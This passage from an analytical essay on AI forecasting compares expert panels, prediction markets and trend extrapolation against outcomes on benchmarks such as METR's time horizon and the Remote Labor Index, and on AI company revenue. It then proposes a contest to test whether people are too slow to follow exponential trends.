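The experts' figure implies a doubling every 216 days, slower than METR's longest-run estimate. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was close to the median expert's forecast, with more than seven months to go. The reconstruction is rough because METR estimated its doubling times for the 50 percent horizon. Still, the panelists could have read those estimates in January, and their forecasts barely allow for the faster growth that METR had seen since 2023.

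The panel also predicted when a model would reach an 80 percent horizon of eight hours. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2028. From a starting point of 1.5 hours, the fastest of the three trends reaches eight hours in November 2026 and the slowest in August 2027. If METR can still measure such long tasks, it should be clear within a year or two whether the panel or the trend lines were closer.

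An earlier wave, in November and December 2025, asked about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected a best score of 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and that the leading models had already solved three different problems between them. A model with a true success rate of 14 percent would solve five or more about 5 percent of the time, and a high score by chance is more likely when the question counts the best of many models. The experts' forecasts were probably too low, but by less than reaching the 2030 figure five years early suggests.

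LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) included a question with no trend line, which was whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. The 277 experts put the chance at 10 percent by 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. A 10 percent forecast of something that happens scores 0.81 on the Brier scale, where lower is better. A rule based on the past, when no AI had done this, would have scored close to 1. One event cannot show that 10 percent was unreasonable, but the proof, like the Olympiad medal, had seemed unlikely based on both human forecasts and past frequencies.

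### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI agent can complete a real freelance project at least as well as the professional who was paid for it. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) introduced the measure and reported that the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. On 9 November 2026, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

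A forecaster who started from the 2.5 percent score needed a growth rate from another source, such as the sixfold yearly rise in odds on MATH or the growth in METR's time horizon. Under METR's fitted curve with a slope of 1, the odds of completing a given task double whenever the horizon doubles. A score of 2.5 percent is odds of 0.0256. If the odds double every 89 days, they rise 18.5-fold to 0.476 over the roughly 375 days between the two reports, which gives a score of 32 percent.

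| Forecast | By 9 November 2026 | By the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Horizon trend since 2019 (reconstructed) | 9% | 10% |
| Growth rate from MATH (reconstructed) | 14% | 17% |
| Horizon trend since 2023 (reconstructed) | 16% | 20% |
| Horizon trend since 2024 (reconstructed) | 32% | 42% |
| Manifold traders, February 2026, median | – | about 30% |
| Outcome | 41.3% | at least 41.3% |

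On Manifold, a site where people bet play money, a February 2026 snapshot of *What will be the best Remote Labor Index score* shows a median forecast near 30 percent for the end of the year. Traders put about a third of the probability on 40 percent or more and about a quarter on less than 20. Only 20 people had traded. Their median was higher than every trend line except the one fitted to the newest models, but it was still too low because the odds doubled about every 79 days, faster than any of METR's estimates.

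The fastest line looks good partly because of the assumed slope. With a slope of 0.6, which makes success depend less sharply on task length, the 89-day trend would have given only 13 percent for November. A forecaster in early 2026 had no strong reason to prefer either slope, or to choose the trend since 2024 over the trend since 2023. The outcome shows that progress was fast, but not that extrapolation would have predicted it.

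Manifold's *In what year will Remote Labor Index automation rate reaches 80%?* was an even thinner market. In March 2026, its seven traders put 65 percent on 2027 and still left 2 percent on 2025, which had ended with a best score far below 80 percent. The flu traders had likewise bet on totals that were no longer possible. For the score to rise from 41.3 to 80 percent, its odds must double two and a half more times. At METR's three rates, it would reach 80 percent between June 2027 and March 2028.

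### When the measure runs out or changes

Extending a trend line works only if next year's measurement means the same as last year's, and in AI it often does not. In January 2026 METR expanded the test behind its time horizon estimates from 170 tasks to 228 and doubled the number that take people eight hours or more. The top of its range for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that staff then found the fitting program had included a penalty term by mistake until early March. Anyone with an open forecast of the time horizon had to guess which versions of the test and the program would be used to resolve it.

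Even a fixed set of tasks gives an uneven scale for measuring AI progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Growth rates measured while models were in the easier range may be a poor guide to later growth. Progress did not slow after models passed that range, however, so recent gains are more impressive on Fithian's scale than on METR's.

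Some tests become too easy to measure a model's full abilities. In June 2026 METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find the model's upper limit. Its staff judged the model "roughly on-trend", relying partly on a small amount of evidence from Anthropic. Because people were using the trend to interpret the model's results, the trend no longer tested the model. By November, Kinniment and colleagues were reporting that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

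Other questions changed after people had made their forecasts. OSWorld's maintainers altered most of its tasks in July 2025, so the scores of 24.5 percent at the start of the AI 2025 survey and 72.6 percent at the end come from different tests. The survey's question about whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion never resolved because OpenAI dropped the category in April. In these cases someone has to decide what counts as the same quantity, and that decision can change which forecast scores best.

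Forecasters also correct trends that they think are misleading. According to *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), Anthropic employees estimated that AI sped up their coding by 1.25 times in one survey and 4 times in another seven months later. The gain above 1 therefore doubled about every two months. The forecasters lengthened the doubling time to about three and a half months to allow for one unusually strong model, and then settled on five months. From a present speed-up of 2 times, a year of growth gives a speed-up of 65 times if the gain doubles every two months and about 6 times if it doubles every five.

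### Revenue and adoption

The largest forecasting error of 2025 was on revenue. The AI 2025 volunteers expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue (a month's revenue times twelve) of $16 billion at the end of the year, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Only 58 percent of the ranges they gave with 80 percent confidence contained that figure.

A simple trend would have made almost the same mistake. Leading companies' revenue had grown about 3.2-fold in 2024, and the survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, so

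$$4.7 \times 3.2 \approx 15.0$$

The starting figure was out of date because OpenAI's part of it came from August 2024. Starting from the end-of-year total of $6.4 billion, the same trend gives $20.5 billion, still a third too low. Separate trend lines for the two main companies are much more accurate. OpenAI was growing 3- to 4-fold a year from about $5.5 billion and Anthropic 10-fold from $0.9 billion, which adds up to $25.5 to $31 billion. These growth rates come from a 2026 analysis that includes 2025, so the calculation benefits from hindsight, but anyone could have seen at the time that Anthropic was growing faster.

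A forecast of no change did best on public opinion. The volunteers expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, up from about 0.4 percent. The actual figure was about 0.6 percent. Some volunteers who gave much higher figures had expected job losses or safety fears to cause alarm.

Most forecasts of AI adoption have not yet resolved. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a panelist expects the share of ride-hailing trips in self-driving cars to double each year, from 2.2 percent in 2027 to about 17 percent in 2030. The median expert on the panel expects 7.3 percent in 2027. If the trend forecast proves more accurate, that would contradict the common claim that people underestimate AI. Generative AI spread faster than the personal computer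 or the internet, reaching about 53 percent of the population within three years, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). A trend based on older technologies would not have predicted this, but products that spread slowly get less attention.

### Dates of broad capability

Nobody can yet score forecasts of when AI will match people at most work. LEAP defines artificial general intelligence as a system that outperforms nine in ten professionals on nearly all non-physical tasks at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do agree by then, the median expert expected this to happen in 2050, and superforecasters expected it in 2047.

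Revisions offer some evidence in the meantime. Forecasters who already use everything they know should be as likely to revise up as down, so a run of revisions in the same direction suggests that they are reacting too slowly. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks how prominent researchers' dates have moved since 2023. LEAP has asked the same people twice how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale where 8 is "technology of the century" and 9 is "technology of the millennium". Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. A single rise is weak evidence of slowness, since good forecasters also change their minds when the news surprises them.

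Accuracy on short-range questions does not show whose long-range dates are right. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on resolved questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risks. In the AI 2025 survey, volunteers who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast benchmark results about as accurately as those who expected them later. The AI Futures Project remarked that accurate benchmark forecasts would "naively" suggest that AI is on track for 2030, but people who expected later dates could make the same argument for theirs.

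People who agree about next year's benchmark scores can still disagree about what the scores mean. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real work from Epoch AI's staff. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its index of benchmark results.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* compared language models with superforecasters on a set of questions about future events. The best model had a Brier score of 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081 (lower is better). Models were improving by 0.016 a year, and at that rate the gap would close in about a year and a quarter. The institute projected that models would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*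 (2026) objects to the way the institute summarised superforecasters' views on this question. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer.

### Too slow, or remembering only the trends that held?

This record may mean that people are too slow to follow exponential growth. Forecasters underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU, the Olympiad result, revenue and, so far, METR's horizon. In each case their forecast was between the value at the time and what happened. Hurricane forecasters are similarly slow to follow a new model run, and the German volunteers did slightly worse than the renewal model while COVID-19 cases were growing exponentially.

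But people do not always forecast less change than trends or models do. British volunteers tended to forecast more COVID-19 cases than the ensemble of models did. The tournament's forecasters expected more progress in climate technology than the trend implied, and the AI 2025 volunteers expected more public concern than the trend implied. People also had a reason to discount MATH's 14-fold jump or FrontierMath's first month, and they were right to do so.

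The opposite reading is that extrapolation looks good because people forget the trends that broke. Suppose researchers follow 40 trends, and each has a 70 percent chance of continuing in any given year. After four years about ten are still intact:

$$40 \times 0.7^4 \approx 9.6$$

Someone who charts only the ten trends that have held so far will find that extrapolation has never failed, even if each trend has only a 70 percent chance of lasting another year. The choice of benchmarks adds to this bias. Researchers design new benchmarks to be hard but within reach, so scores tend to rise quickly in the first years, and they stop reporting a benchmark once models get close to the maximum score. Few people now cite adversarial CIFAR-10, where progress has been slow, as evidence about the pace of AI.

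The magma threshold at the Svartsengi volcano is the clearest hazard case of a forecasting rule that worked at first and then failed, since it gave several good warnings before it broke down. An epidemic renewal model can likewise look excellent until people change their behaviour. Tetlock's extrapolation rules are better evidence of how well trends forecast, because he applied them to questions chosen in advance, including those where the trend broke. The Forecasting Research Institute did the same in its tournament.

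But forgotten breaks in trends cannot explain the whole record in AI, because some of the largest breaks were upward. Progress by 2026 was much faster than OpenAI's old trend in pretraining loss and most of the trend lines for the Remote Labor Index had implied. An epidemic runs out of people to infect and a magma store depends on its supply, so a downturn is likely sooner or later. Benchmark scores cannot exceed 100 percent, but nobody knows where the abilities they measure will level off. The lag and the selection could both be real, because people may adjust too little to trends that continue and still be right to distrust a trend picked at random.

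### A contest that would separate them

The organisers would have to choose the series before anyone knows which ones will keep growing. A list of about 40 could include well-known benchmarks, robustness tests, company revenues, self-driving trips and the share of firms that use AI. A computer would then forecast each series with three fixed rules, which assume no change, growth at the long-run rate and growth at last year's rate. For any series with a ceiling of 100 percent, it would apply the rules to the odds. It would set the width of each forecast range from that rule's past errors.

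Forecasters would give a range for each series twice, before and after seeing the three lines, and the organisers would compare all the forecasts by weighted interval score. If people are too slow, the trend rules should beat them across the whole list, and people's forecasts should improve after they see the lines. If selection explains the record, the rules should win only on the famous series. The regression for $\beta$ would show how much weight to give people's departures from the trend.

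The contest also needs a written rule for measures that change or are discontinued. If a benchmark's maintainers change it, both sides' forecasts should be scored on the version that existed when they were made, as long as someone can still run it. If the owner of a series abandons it, the published totals should count it as unresolved rather than omit it.

Sample size is the main difficulty. If trend rules truly beat people on 60 percent of independent questions, the lead needs about 100 of them to reach two standard errors. One strong model can raise scores on many benchmarks at once, so 40 questions are worth far fewer than 40. With an average correlation of $\rho$ between the results, the effective number is

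$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.1, 40 questions are equivalent to about 8 independent ones, and with a correlation of 0.5, to fewer than 2. If questions were due every quarter and the correlation were 0.1, the contest would take about three years, assuming that results in different quarters are independent. The correlation between questions is another reason to include revenue and adoption, which depend less on any single model release.

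Researchers can run a smaller test almost at once with AI Digest's AI 2026 survey. It closed to entries on 25 January, and its questions come due at the end of December. Researchers can compute what the three rules would have forecast on 25 January from scores published by that day. They would have to fix the rules before looking at the results, but anyone who follows AI already knows many of those results.
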